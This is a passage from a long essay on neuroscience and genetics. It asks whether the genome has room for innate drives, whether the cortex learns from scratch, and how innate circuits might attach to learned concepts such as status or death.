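These results are good evidence that a short description can contain a specific skill, but some of the compression is easy to achieve. Artificial networks usually have many more weights than they need, and a standard method can delete 90 per cent of them with little loss of performance. The highest compression ratio in the experiments is also far below the roughly half a million that a human brain would require. Shuvaev and colleagues expect the ratio to rise with size, since doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. But the small network has to encode the skill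 as well as distinguish the neurons, and a more complicated skill presumably needs a longer description.

The training method is also unrealistic, because it copies what the large network has learned back into the genome, whereas animals do not pass on their learning through DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used the method for efficiency. They think ordinary selection could have a similar effect, but much more slowly. Even so, the experiments show what a genome could do, not how much of the human brain is built that way.

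### The gene shortage

An older version of the argument is based on the number of genes instead of bits. In 2000 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that humans have a "gene shortage", meaning too few genes to control their behaviour. Soon afterwards the first draft of the human genome turned out to contain about 30,000 genes, far fewer than many people had expected, and some newspapers called this a victory for nurture over nature. The current count is about 20,000.

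Ehrlich and Feldman (2003), in *Genes and Cultures*, restated the case against both evolutionary psychology and behaviour genetics. They wrote that humans have only about three times as many genes as fruit flies, yet marry, found charities, build hydrogen bombs and compose sonatas. They doubted that a few additional genes explained all this, and thought the extra genes had probably helped build a larger, more flexible brain, which culture then filled.

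The journal printed replies in the same issue. The anthropologist Thomas Schoenemann called the shortage irrelevant, because nobody had argued that genes control every aspect of behaviour. He thought Ehrlich and Feldman had confused the claim that genes influence many behaviours with the claim that each behaviour has its own genes. The psychologist Gary Marcus answered the argument in his book *The Birth of the Mind* (2004). According to a review, the gene shortage was one of the two main arguments he set out to answer, and the other was that the developing brain is too flexible for genes to matter much. In a passage from the book quoted on Goodreads, Marcus compares each gene to a single line in a computer program.

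Counting genes is a poor way to measure the information in a genome. Most of the conserved sequence doesn't code for proteins, and some of this noncoding sequence determines when and where each gene is active. According to Quanta Magazine, the genome has hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, which are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. A gene may respond to many enhancers, and an enhancer may affect several genes. Flies and humans could therefore have very different brains even if they had the same number of genes.

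Ehrlich and Feldman anticipated part of this. They granted that a handful of genes could in theory program millions of behaviours, much as one mountain stream can create a complex delta when it reaches a plain. But they thought such behaviour would be very stereotyped and hard for selection to adjust. In this comparison, changing the stream (the genes) alters the whole delta, whereas a few large rocks (the environment) will divert a single channel. Most genes affect more than one process, so a mutation that usefully changed one preference might damage something else.

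This argument is better than the one from shortage, because it would apply to a genome of any size. But selection evidently can make fairly specific changes. The deer mice that Zador describes are close relatives, yet they instinctively dig dramatically different burrows. The anthropologist Edward Hagen made a similar point in reply to Ehrlich and Feldman, who had doubted that genes could program different mating strategies into male and female brains, which are minor variants of the same complicated structure. Hagen noted that natural selection had given uteruses to females and not to males. His example is an organ rather than a preference, but it shows that development can produce large and specific differences from nearly the same set of genes.

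### How much information selection can maintain

Every generation introduces copying errors, so a genome might be unable to keep useful information even if it has plenty of space. Yudkowsky (2007) tried to calculate the resulting limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He published this in the same year as his essay on the thousand shards of desire, so he evidently saw no conflict between a small genome and many innate drives.

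Yudkowsky's calculation starts from the number of offspring that fail to reproduce. If two parents have four children and two of them go on to reproduce, selection has eliminated half the possibilities, which is one bit. If they have 16 children and two reproduce, it is three bits. He took one bit per generation as a reasonable figure for mammals.

Next he considered how many errors this much selection can remove, using an old principle of population genetics often summarised as "one mutation, one death". A very harmful mutation kills the first embryo that carries it. A mutation that raises the risk of death by only 0.01 per cent may spread to 10,000 people before it kills one. Either way, it takes about one death to remove the mutation. The error rate in mammals is about $10^{-8}$ per base in each generation, so a hundred million useful bases would pick up one new error on average each time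 an animal reproduced. Yudkowsky concluded that selection could not maintain more than about a hundred million useful bases. At two bits per base, the useful part of the human genome would come to at most 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, but the simulation did not confirm it. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the limit could be much higher. Yudkowsky added a notice to the essay asking readers not to cite his calculation. A summary on LessWrong explains the probable error. Even if every mutation has to be removed by a death, one death can remove many mutations at once, because the animals that die tend to carry more mutations than average.

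The effect is large. Suppose that animals carry $N$ harmful mutations on average. If they mate at random, the better and worse halves of the population will differ by roughly $\sqrt{N}$ mutations, so eliminating the worse half removes about $\sqrt{N}$ from the average. If $L$ is the number of useful bases and $\mu$ is the error rate, each generation adds $\mu L$ new errors. $N$ cannot be greater than $L$, so at the limit

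$$\mu L \approx \sqrt{L}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad L \approx \frac{1}{\mu^2}$$

With an error rate of $10^{-8}$, the limit is $10^{16}$ bases, about three million times the length of the whole genome. Real selection is far less efficient than this, because healthy animals often die by chance while less healthy ones survive, so the calculation shows only that the original limit does not follow from its premises.

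Population geneticists have since reached a similar conclusion by more careful methods. Early work put the limit at about $1/\mu$ useful sites, which at this error rate is again a hundred million. Watkins's *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel* treated selection as a channel that sends information into the genome, and obtained a different result for sexual reproduction. Hledík and colleagues confirm that a population can exceed the old limit if sex shuffles its members' genes and selection on each site is weak. They simulated 1,000 sites that all affected one trait. Selection barely changed the frequencies at any single site, maintaining less than a tenth of a bit there, but it maintained 88 bits of information about the trait across all the sites.

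The comparison of 240 mammals gives a direct reason to reject the figure of 25 megabytes. Yudkowsky estimated that selection could protect at most a hundred million bases from errors, but Ponting reports at least 332 million that it seems to have protected. How much information a real genome maintains is still an open question. Selection may well be able to sustain only a limited amount, but nobody has derived a limit low enough to make a large set of innate drives unlikely.

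### Room for a set of drives

The small network that generated the 94 per cent accurate digit recogniser has 1,973 parameters, which fill about eight kilobytes at 32 bits each, a common format. If an innate drive needs a detector of similar complexity, 200 drives would take up 1.6 megabytes, or about 2 per cent of the conserved sequence. Yudkowsky's thousand drives would take up nearly 10 per cent, which is a lot for DNA that also has to build the rest of the body, though not impossible. Byrnes's guess of thousands of lines of pseudocode would take up a few hundred kilobytes as ordinary text.

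These comparisons are crude, because nobody knows how efficiently DNA can encode a detector or the circuits that respond to it. A drive for sugar needs only a taste receptor and a connection to the reward circuitry, while a drive that responds to other people's opinions might need much more elaborate circuitry. Drives can also share parts. A face detector could serve attachment, fear of strangers and sexual attraction, and the genome would have to encode it only once.

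The genome has less room for drives that evolved only in humans. Neural Networks and Deep Learning's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* puts the difference between humans and chimpanzees at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits (31 megabytes). If the share of these differences that matters is no higher than in the rest of the genome, fewer than four megabytes remain for everything that sets human bodies and brains apart. That would hold at most about 450 new detectors of the size assumed above, and only if nothing else in the genome changed. A long list of separate new drives for music, elegance and curiosity about mathematics would have to share this space with the changes needed for upright walking and a larger brain. Strengthening a drive that apes already had might require changing only a few base pairs.

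A large set of innate drives could therefore fit within the limit, and the drives would not have to be simple, since 83 megabytes is a very long description. A separate instruction for every synapse involved in an adult's preferences could not fit. However, the genome's size does not explain why people have to learn their more particular attachments. Byrnes says that he likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and 5,000 other things. At eight kilobytes each, detectors for all of them would take about 40 megabytes. A genome of 775 megabytes could physically hold that much, but his genes contain no detector for Dani because his ancestors never met Dani.

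## Whether the cortex starts without built-in knowledge

The genome has room for a large set of innate drives, but nearly all of them may be outside the cortex. Byrnes thinks so, and Pope and Turner's shard theory starts from much the same assumption. In *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes says he is "quite confident" that the cortex has to learn everything useful it does. His main reason is that he has spent years assuming this while trying to explain facts about brains and behaviour, and he thinks a false assumption would have led him to a dead end by now. Others cannot easily check this, because he also judges whether each explanation works. The experimental evidence is more mixed.

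### Newborns, and rats without a cortex

If the cortex knows nothing useful at birth, other parts of the brain must produce any useful behaviour a newborn shows. In 1991, the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson thought the evidence suggested that "newborn perceptuomotor activity is mainly controlled by subcortical mechanisms", meaning structures below the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) go further in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*. They reviewed how infant mammals come to control their movements, and concluded that the cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. If they are right, a newborn's gaze is mostly evidence about its brainstem, although psychologists who infer what infants know from where they look and what they reach for often assume that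 the cortex produces these movements.

Their conclusion is about what the cortex can make the body do, but a cortex that cannot yet move the eyes might still hold knowledge. It does receive information early. *Neural decoding reveals specialized kinematic tuning after an abrupt cortical transition* (Glanz, Sokoloff and Blumberg, 2023) examines how the primary motor cortex represents limb movements. Over a long period of development, this area forms a sensory representation of movement. After an abrupt transition, its activity carries more information, and its encoding of movement varies more between animals. One would expect such differences if each animal learns its own code, but accidents of growth could also cause them.

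Other psychologists dispute Blumberg and Adolph's claim that the cortex has no influence before the age of three to six months. Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, propose that the cortex influences eye movements weakly from the start and gradually more strongly. In a separate reply, critics complained that Blumberg and Adolph do not explain how control passes from the brainstem to the cortex. They suggested that the cortex comes to adjust a brainstem system that keeps working alongside it.

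The dispute bears on values because, according to a theory called core knowledge, infants have early versions of adult ideas about number, morality and much else. In *Infant action and cognition* (2023), Blumberg and Adolph say that the continuity of moral reasoning between infants and adults is one of the things at stake. If the newborn cortex already contained moral ideas, that would directly support the evolved-values premise. But even Liu and colleagues hold that the newborn cortex only weakly influences eye movements, so these movements are poor evidence of what it contains.

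Byrnes adds two reasons for caution about studies of infants. First, some of the findings may be wrong. Two respected books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, but researchers have argued about this for decades, and newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Second, infants learn quickly, and a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds. A reader pointed out that four-month-olds seem to match certain speech sounds with round shapes and others with spiky ones, as adults do. That study tested 12 infants and excluded another 13. Byrnes replied that four months is plenty of time to learn, and that infants everywhere share the same physics and the same kind of body.

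The same reader doubted that a brainstem could guide a newborn Virginia opossum, which climbs into its mother's pouch and finds one of 13 teats after less than two weeks in the womb. Byrnes answered with a 1982 study by Carter and colleagues, who removed the cortex of infant rats and reported that the pups "appear to suckle normally" and grow into healthy adults. He took this to mean the pups also find the nipple by themselves, though he had not checked the original study. Following a smell and turning at random after hitting an obstacle might be enough to find it.

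Rats without a cortex also play. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats* (1994), Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues removed the cortex from newborn rats and later put them together in pairs. The rats pinned each other about half as often as normal rats and for less time, but their play looked essentially normal and was just as vigorous on a platform that measured movement. This is more relevant to human values than suckling is, because play is social and appears weeks after birth. The result suggests that the urge to play comes from below the cortex. However, the rats kept their striatum and cerebellum, which Byrnes also assigns to the Learning Subsystem. Removing the cortex also can't show that a healthy cortex starts out empty, only that an animal doesn't need its cortex for some behaviour.

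### Similar tissue, different jobs

Adults use different areas of the cortex for vision, language, planning and movement, yet the areas look much alike. Byrnes argues that if they all run roughly the same algorithm, learning must explain most of the difference in what they do. AI supports this idea, since engineers train networks of one general design to produce text, images, music or robot movements.

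The uniformity is only approximate. Some parts of the cortex have three layers and most have six, and one map distinguishes 180 areas. Byrnes regards these variations as different settings of one algorithm, partly because the three-layered cortex changes gradually into the six-layered kind. Two unrelated algorithms could hardly blend like this and still work at every intermediate step.

An experiment on ferrets gives more direct support. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, cite it as an example of one sense taking over tissue that another has left unused. Researchers removed the relay that normally carries signals to the auditory cortex, and nerve fibres carrying signals from the eyes grew into the area instead. The auditory cortex then developed groups of cells that respond to visible edges at particular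 angles, much as the visual cortex does. This suggests that the input to the auditory cortex largely determines what it comes to represent.

The cortex could in principle be uniform without learning from scratch if similar-looking patches inherited different connection strengths. The digit network of Shuvaev and colleagues worked this way. Its units were simple and similar, and all its inherited knowledge was in the strengths of the connections. Some researchers call this idea evolutionary pretraining. Byrnes rejects it and says he cannot see how the cortex could be uniform without learning from scratch.

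*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint posted in February 2026, gives a fuller version of the argument from cell types in Marblestone's essay. It draws on several 2023 atlases of the whole mouse brain, for which researchers recorded which genes were active in individual cells and sorted the cells into thousands of types. They found the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep structures, although the neuroscientist Richard Masland had once estimated that the cortex might contain 1,000 types.

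The preprint describes the contrast with a power law. If a region has $N$ neurons and $T$ types of neuron, then

$$T \propto N^{b}$$

With $b = 1$, a region with twice as many neurons would have twice as many types. The exponent is below 1 for the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, so larger regions consist mostly of extra copies of the same types. It is above 1 for the hypothalamus, pallidum and brainstem. The preprint interprets the first group as a learning subsystem, which grows as an artificial network does when engineers add weights, and the second as a steering subsystem, in which each new reflex or drive needs its own circuit. For example, the circuit for swallowing must contract dozens of head muscles in order while checking that the animal is not breathing in.

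These terms are Byrnes's, and the preprint's acknowledgments credit him with inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. The preprint's interpretation of the atlases therefore does not independently support his, although the atlases themselves are independent evidence. The atlases record which genes a cell uses but not which other cells it connects to, so they cannot show whether the wiring of the cortex holds knowledge. They do make built-in knowledge somewhat harder to explain, because growing neurons find their targets partly by molecular labels, and cells that use nearly the same genes have fewer labels to distinguish them. But the atlases sample adult brains, and some labels may exist only while the brain is growing.

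### Wiring that nothing can read at first

Byrnes has a more technical argument, which concerns a common arrangement of neurons called pattern separation. He explains it with a restaurant chain that wants to predict sales at possible new sites. An engineer collects figures such as local unemployment and grocery prices, mixes them in thousands of random combinations, and then trains a simple network to predict sales from the mixtures. If $x$ is the list of original figures,

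$$h = f(Rx), \qquad y = w \cdot h$$

where $R$ is a fixed table of random numbers, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, $h$ is the long list of mixtures and $y$ is the prediction. Only the weights $w$ change during training. By luck, some of the mixtures will be useful, and the network learns to rely on those. An engineer would usually do better to train $R$ as well, but Byrnes thinks neurons may find it difficult or impossible to pass corrections back through several layers, whereas adjusting one layer is easy.

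If $R$ is different in every animal, no $w$ that genes could specify would work for all of them. Each animal would have to learn its own weights, and selection could not give it a head start, however useful one might be. Many neuroscientists think that tiny neurons called granule cells separate patterns in this way. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of the brain's neurons. The hippocampus and an input layer of many areas of the cortex also contain them.

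The argument therefore depends on whether the mixing is random. Byrnes finds it hard to imagine that a genome of less than one gigabyte specifies the exact connections of 50 billion cells, but a short rule can specify an enormous number of connections, so the genome's size alone does not show that the mixing is random. Fruit flies provide better evidence. Genetically identical flies have different connections in the mushroom body, their equivalent structure, so their genes cannot have fixed the details. Byrnes says he is not sure about vertebrates. Even in flies, some of the neurons that receive the mushroom body's output also seem to receive signals that bypass the mixing, and he concedes that these neurons might do slightly better than chance from birth.

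The neuroscientist who had questioned Byrnes about the brain's starting point accepted the argument for the cerebellum and the fly but doubted it for the cortex. The motor cortex lacks a proper layer of granule cells, and the neuroscientist did not believe that connections from this layer to the next start out random elsewhere in the cortex. So the argument is weakest for the cortex, where a person's concepts of fairness or friendship probably form.

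### Neurons tuned before the eyes open

Many neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to an edge at one angle and weakly to edges at others. This preference, known as orientation selectivity, does not come only from seeing edges. Kittens and ferrets already have it when they first open their eyes, about one week and one month after birth respectively. Some light gets through closed eyelids, so researchers also raised ferrets in darkness from before the age at which such light could affect the cortex. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence*, a 2018 review, reports that those ferrets had orientation-selective neurons too.

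Neurons in the visual cortex also form orderly maps without visual experience. *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain* describes normal maps in kittens deprived of vision for their first three weeks. The visual cortex of monkeys and ferrets devotes more circuitry to horizontal and vertical edges than to slanted ones, and this bias does not depend on seeing more horizontal and vertical edges while growing up.

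Vision is still necessary for normal development, and the maps deteriorate if the deprivation continues. *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons*, a study of inhibitory neurons, reports an average orientation selectivity of 0.22 in young animals whose eyelids had been sewn shut for five to eight days, compared with 0.54 in animals that had briefly been able to see. A value of 0 means no preference. The groups had only four and six animals. Selectivity for the direction in which an edge moves depends more on experience. The 2018 review reports that cats and ferrets lack it when they open their eyes and acquire it only by seeing.

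Orientation selectivity is the best evidence that the cortex has useful structure before it meets the outside world, but this selectivity may still be learned. Before the retina can respond to light, bursts of activity spread across it in waves. According to *Cross-Talk of Low-Level Sensory and High-Level Cognitive Processing*, the waves travel along the optic nerve to a relay in the thalamus and then to the visual cortex, and their properties change as the cortex develops. In rodents the waves occur after birth, because the retina becomes sensitive to light only in the second week, but researchers have recorded such waves in fetal macaques. Byrnes has suggested that the cortex might start to learn from them.

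When the neuroscientist raised orientation selectivity as an objection, Byrnes asked whether it would appear without the retinal waves. The neuroscientist answered that blocking them disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Mice that lack the beta-2 gene have less coordinated waves, so they fail to follow moving stripes and their neurons respond to abnormal patches of the visual field. This supports Byrnes's hypothesis but also makes it harder to refute. If the genome can arrange the retina's activity so that the cortex learns to detect edges, it has determined what the cortex learns without building any knowledge into the cortex itself. Waves in a sheet of cells can resemble moving edges, but they are much less likely to resemble a friend or a broken promise.

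At the other extreme, some adult visual habits look built in but vary between cultures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. One of Turner's readers cited a 1966 study by Segall and colleagues, who tested people from a wide range of societies. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled at all. The researchers suspected that people learn the illusion by growing up among the square corners of buildings.

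### Fish raised without nerve impulses

Barabási and colleagues set out to raise an animal whose neurons could not fire, and which therefore could not benefit from retinal waves. They used zebrafish larvae because their brains develop within days. When a six-day-old larva sees stripes moving sideways, it turns and swims with them, which would keep it in place in a stream. The researchers measured the share of turns that were in the correct direction.

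The researchers first raised larvae in complete darkness. These larvae made 94.9 per cent of their turns correctly, compared with 96.7 per cent for normal larvae, and scored 94 per cent on their first trial. But they had been swimming for days, and their neurons had been active. For the main experiment, the researchers kept larvae in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks nerve impulses, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day. In their first hour off the drug, the fish chose correctly only 55 per cent of the time. They reached 75 per cent after two hours, 89 per cent after six and 93 per cent after a day.

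The fish recovered in the dark, but this gradual improvement might still have been rapid learning. To find out, the researchers recorded brain activity in three fish as the drug wore off. If the neurons had been learning, they should have responded to movement in any direction at first and become selective later. Instead, they became responsive and selective at the same rate, which suggests that the circuits were already complete and the drug had only been suppressing them.

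The drug also harmed the fish, which had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders and swam less than half as often as normal fish. The block may also have been incomplete. *Efficacy of Tricaine (MS-222) and Hypothermia as Anesthetic Agents* reports that 15 minutes in 168 milligrams of tricaine per litre did not completely silence neurons that respond to motion, and Barabási and colleagues used only 60 to 100 milligrams per litre. But they applied it for days, and their electrical recordings showed no spontaneous impulses after many hours of exposure. They also point out that tricaine leaves other forms of signalling between cells intact.

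The result is strong evidence against the view that vertebrate brains in general need activity to build working circuits, but it is weak evidence about the cortex. The neurons were in the hindbrain, the pretectum and the tectum. The tectum is the fish's counterpart of the superior colliculus, which Byrnes already thinks is built by genes. Selectivity for direction develops in the fish's tectum without any activity but requires visual experience in the cortex of cats and ferrets. This contrast might even support his view, but only weakly, because the species are so different.

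Barabási and colleagues also discuss older work on mammals, which is closer to the question. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of a kitten, the open eye took over much of the closed eye's share of the visual cortex. When they closed both eyes, the cortex was remarkably normal. Barabási and colleagues infer that competition between the eyes caused the damage in the first case, although many people had concluded from it that experience builds the circuits. Other researchers bred mouse embryos whose neurons could not release neurotransmitter, and the embryos' brains still had normal anatomy. Those mice died at birth, so nobody could find out whether their circuits worked.

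### When a growing brain starts

Engineers know when an artificial network starts to learn because they set its weights before training it. The neuroscientist who doubted that the brain has any such moment listed some candidates: when the first synapses form, when the surplus ones have gone, or when all the senses have begun to send signals. On this view, whether an early change counts as construction or learning is a matter of taste. Evidence about edge detectors seems to support this, since one could describe the effect of retinal waves either way.

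The neuroscientist thought a program doing the cortex's work could conceivably pass Byrnes's test, but expected it to need a great deal of genetic information. Learning everything without a head start seemed infeasible in practice. The neuroscientist's example was convolutional networks, which engineers invented because networks without built-in assumptions about images learned too slowly.

Byrnes thought the same example supported him. Suppose an image has 32 rows of 32 pixels, and a network transforms it into another grid of the same size. If every output can depend on every pixel, the network has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or more than a million. A convolutional layer might instead compute each output from a pixel and its eight neighbours:

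$$y_{i,j} = \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\ \sum_{b=-1}^{1} w_{a,b}\; x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

The layer now has only nine weights, which it uses everywhere in the image, and this makes learning much faster. But the formula does not set the values of those weights, so the network still has to learn them. The cortex could likewise inherit an elaborate architecture and still have to learn everything it knows about the animal's surroundings.

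Some built-in weights would also be compatible with Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch, which depends on whether a region's output helps the animal. An engineer could set a network's first layer by hand to detect edges and leave the later layers random, and the network would still identify what is in a picture no better than chance. Orientation-selective neurons at birth therefore need not contradict Byrnes, but they are harder to reconcile with Pope and Turner's assumption that the details of cortical wiring start out random. The neuroscientist was willing to suppose that all the genetic information is in the architecture and the learning rule, but did not think the biology had established it.

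### How much the argument about values needs

Turner treats learning from scratch as sufficient for his conclusion but not necessary. If genes do build edge detectors in the visual cortex, other genes could connect a circuit to those detectors, because their position is predictable. But this would not help genes locate the neurons that will represent death or cheating.

Byrnes took a similar view when a reader described a circuit that mostly learns but has a few useful connections from the start. He doubted that any part of the brain works this way, but said that little important would change if it did. The genome still could not encode what most neurons would come to represent, nearly all the information in the adult circuit would still come from learning, and an animal would still need a separate sensory system for reliable instincts.

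The weaker assumption still needs its own evidence, however, and most of these experiments concern early vision and movement. A more serious challenge would be evidence that newborns have cells in a predictable part of the cortex that respond to people helping or cheating one another and connect to the reward circuitry. Nobody has reported such cells, but the available methods might well miss them.

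People could have many innate values even if the cortex starts empty. The preprint on cell types counts compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the drives of the steering subsystem. It also cites case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made people feel despair or shame, or become extremely generous. These cases show that deep brain structures can trigger complicated social feelings, but they don't explain how a brain comes to feel shame on the right occasions.

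## How innate circuits might attach to learned concepts

People care about their status, their relatives and fair treatment, even if genes cannot specify which neurons will represent these things. Something must therefore connect innate drives to concepts that each brain learns. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem and gives an example in *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* (revised 2025), another part of his series. An acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics that seems to imply she thinks he is stupid. He needs concepts of Rita, politics and conversation that his cortex has learned to understand the remark, but the remark triggers a reaction that he believes is innate. He concedes that the problem may have no solution, in which case his whole picture of the brain would be wrong.

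Turner's argument about inaccessible concepts grew partly out of this problem. Several readers replied with mechanisms that might avoid the problem, and Byrnes has since worked out his own in much more detail.

### Crude detectors and critical periods

Cannell thinks evolution must have solved the problem many times, because learning circuits have always had to work alongside older innate ones. In his proposed solution, proxy matching, genes build a simple detector for something that usually accompanies the real target. During a critical period early in life, the detector picks out the learned circuit that matches it best, and that circuit gradually takes over the detector's job. The detector can be very crude, since it only has to separate the target from the other things a young animal is likely to meet.

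Imprinting is Cannell's clearest example. In his description, a newly hatched chick has a detector for large moving things that stay nearby, which are nearly always its parents. A learned circuit later takes over, and the chick then follows only those parents. If a person or a glider is nearby during the critical period, the chick can imprint on that instead. A crude detector would produce this mistake, unlike a detailed innate description of a hen.

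Cannell explains the lack of attraction between siblings in a similar way. People can't sense how many genes they share with someone, but the brain can register who was around most during childhood and reduce sexual attraction to them, which is called the Westermarck effect. Close relatives who grew up apart never triggered this mechanism, so they can find each other attractive. Cannell also suggests that the brain estimates kinship from familiarity, perhaps from how much of the cortex it devotes to representing a person.

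The proposal becomes more speculative as the target concept gets further from the senses. Cannell's account of jealousy needs two steps. Innate circuits first attach attraction to a particular person, and other circuits then respond to signs of that person's interest in somebody else, such as smiles, glances and laughter. This is plausible, but he cites no experiment that distinguishes it from the possibility that people learn jealousy by working out what they stand to lose.

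Turner replied that imprinting depends on sensory cues, which the genome can access. When another commenter suggested that rough proxies might also pick out cheating or status, Turner asked what the proxy could be. He had considered candidates such as a detector for bodily anger, but found none that would explain why people care so reliably about punishing cheats. Cannell answered that proxies only have to be reliable in a normal upbringing.

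Turner's reply is correct about the detector but leaves out part of what imprinting achieves. Genes can encode a large moving shape but not the appearance of one particular hen, yet the chick ends up following that hen, so an innate response has become attached to something learned. The commenter who had suggested proxies saw two ways this could happen. The detector might reward the chick for staying near its mother, and the chick would learn a concept of her because that helps it get the reward. Or the detector might label the concept directly, and other innate circuits could then use the label. Shard theory relies on the first process, but the commenter expected brains to use both.

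### Signals from the body

Kulveit argues that genes must have built control systems with fairly complicated goals long before the cortex existed. A single cell can grow into an elephant, with an enormous number of cells in the right places, and organisms without any neurons find food and avoid danger. In his view, evolution only had to connect the newer brain to these older systems, mostly through interoception, the brain's sense of the state of its own body. It did not have to search a learned world model for the goals.

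Hunger shows how this might work. Older circuits already detect when the body is short of food, and the newer brain receives their signals as a feeling. Kulveit follows predictive processing, a theory in which the brain predicts its own inputs and acts to make some of those predictions come true. In this account, genes fix the prediction that the body will not be hungry. The newer brain learns what keeps this prediction accurate, and so comes to care about bread, shops and wages.

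Kulveit thinks genes can fairly easily point to sex or love of family in the same way. Turner could not see how bodily signals would help with love of family. But he did not consider family very inaccessible, since some relatives are usually close enough to see or hear. He also raised the possibility, which favours Kulveit, that evolution built circuits that could find food in the simpler world models of our distant ancestors, and that we inherited those circuits.

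In his later review of Turner's essay, Kulveit added that the newer brain learns many of its concepts partly to predict bodily signals. Those concepts would be connected to the older circuits from the start, so little would need to be attached afterward. Turner expected some of this to happen but still wanted evidence that it applied to abstract ideas.

Kulveit's proposal identifies a channel through which innate circuits and learned concepts could influence each other. It works well for hunger and thirst, where the body supplies the signal. But an insult does not change the body until some part of the brain has recognised it as one, so Kulveit still needs to explain what first connects the innate circuits to the learned concept.

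### A few stored examples

Another commenter, who had debated the question with Turner on EleutherAI's forum, suggested that genes could encode a test for locating a concept after the brain has learned about the world. In his deliberately silly illustration, the genome stores ten pictures of trees, and a circuit runs through them to identify the neuron that responds most strongly. The genome therefore doesn't have to specify in advance where that neuron will be. He did not think genes store actual pictures, but thought they might encode a compressed set of conditions that a concept has to meet.

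The same method might find the concept of death. Death follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. These clues do not define death exactly, but they might be enough to distinguish it from a person's other concepts. The commenter thought this would explain why people disagree about unusual cases of death or happiness, since a few examples don't determine exactly what a concept covers. It would also explain why very small children, whose world models are still poor, put themselves in danger with no apparent fear.

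Pope objected that people's concepts of death vary too much for this to work. The commenter replied that the important parts vary little, because even people who believe in ghosts accept that the dead have less influence than the living. But he conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears instead of having its own circuit.

The proposal has two serious weaknesses. It requires machinery that can present examples to a grown brain and compare the responses of billions of neurons, and nobody has found such machinery. Most of the clues to death are also learned concepts, as Turner pointed out, so genes would have to find those first. Turner compared the idea to proposals for controlling AI that sound reasonable but fail when tried.

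Another reader suggested that the brain could store the face it sees most often in early childhood, or the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid. Turner agreed that genes could do this, but said it would probably not locate the concept of family in anyone's world model. This version still improves on the ten pictures, because the examples come from the child's surroundings and the genome does not have to store them.

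### Predictors that learn from hindsight

Byrnes's proposal also takes its examples from experience. Suppose a child eats cake for the first time. The brainstem reacts to the taste of sugar without any learning. At the same moment, patterns of activity in the child's cortex represent icing, candles and the word "cake". A small group of neurons, usually in the striatum or amygdala, receives many of these patterns as input. The Steering Subsystem sends this group a signal that sugar has arrived, and the group adjusts its connections so that the same patterns will predict sugar next time.

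In the simplest rule of this kind, the prediction $p$ is a weighted sum of the cortical patterns $c_i$, and each weight $w_i$ changes in proportion to the error:

$$p = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(s - p)\,c_i$$

Here $s$ is the correct answer that the Steering Subsystem supplies afterwards, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If one pattern is active with strength 1, and $s = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5 after the first cake, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. The brain's rule is no doubt more complicated.

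The predictor then responds to the thought of cake even when no cake is in the room. The Steering Subsystem can act on this prediction as if sugar were on its way, so the child's mouth waters. If the child is hungry, the Steering Subsystem can also send a positive signal, which makes a plan to get cake more attractive. Genes only have to determine where the predictor is, what broad kind of input it receives and which signal trains it. They do not have to specify which cortical neurons will represent cake, because the learning rule finds them.

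Imprinting fits the same scheme. Byrnes suggests that a gosling has a predictor reserved for its mother. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple visual detector trains this predictor on whatever looks roughly like a mother, which can include a boot or a box. The error signal then stays at zero for the rest of the goose's life, so the predictor keeps responding to the same object. Byrnes says he has not read enough research on imprinting to know whether this is right. If it is, Cannell's proxy matching is largely a special case of a learned predictor.

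He gives a similar sketch of why small children often fear strangers. An innate circuit triggers fear at the sight, sound or smell of an adult unless the child's predictors forecast comfort. A stranger therefore frightens the child at first. If the stranger stays and plays for a while and nothing bad happens, the predictors learn to forecast play, and the next visit goes better. Genes can thus produce a fear of unfamiliar adults without specifying which adults will be familiar.

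### The rats that suddenly wanted salt

Byrnes also uses learned predictors to explain an experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan published in 2014. They raised rats that had never been short of salt. In a test cage, a small stick came out of the wall and a sound played for eight seconds. As the stick withdrew, a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon disliked the stick, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. Then the researchers injected the rats with chemicals that made them feel severely short of salt. Almost at once, the rats went to the stick, jumped on it and gnawed it, although they got no salt water this time.

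A system that learned what to want only from past rewards would not have behaved like this, because every experience with the stick had been unpleasant and the rats had never tasted strong salt when they needed it. Genes could not have built in a liking for the stick either. Byrnes made this argument in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an early essay that he has since marked as out of date.

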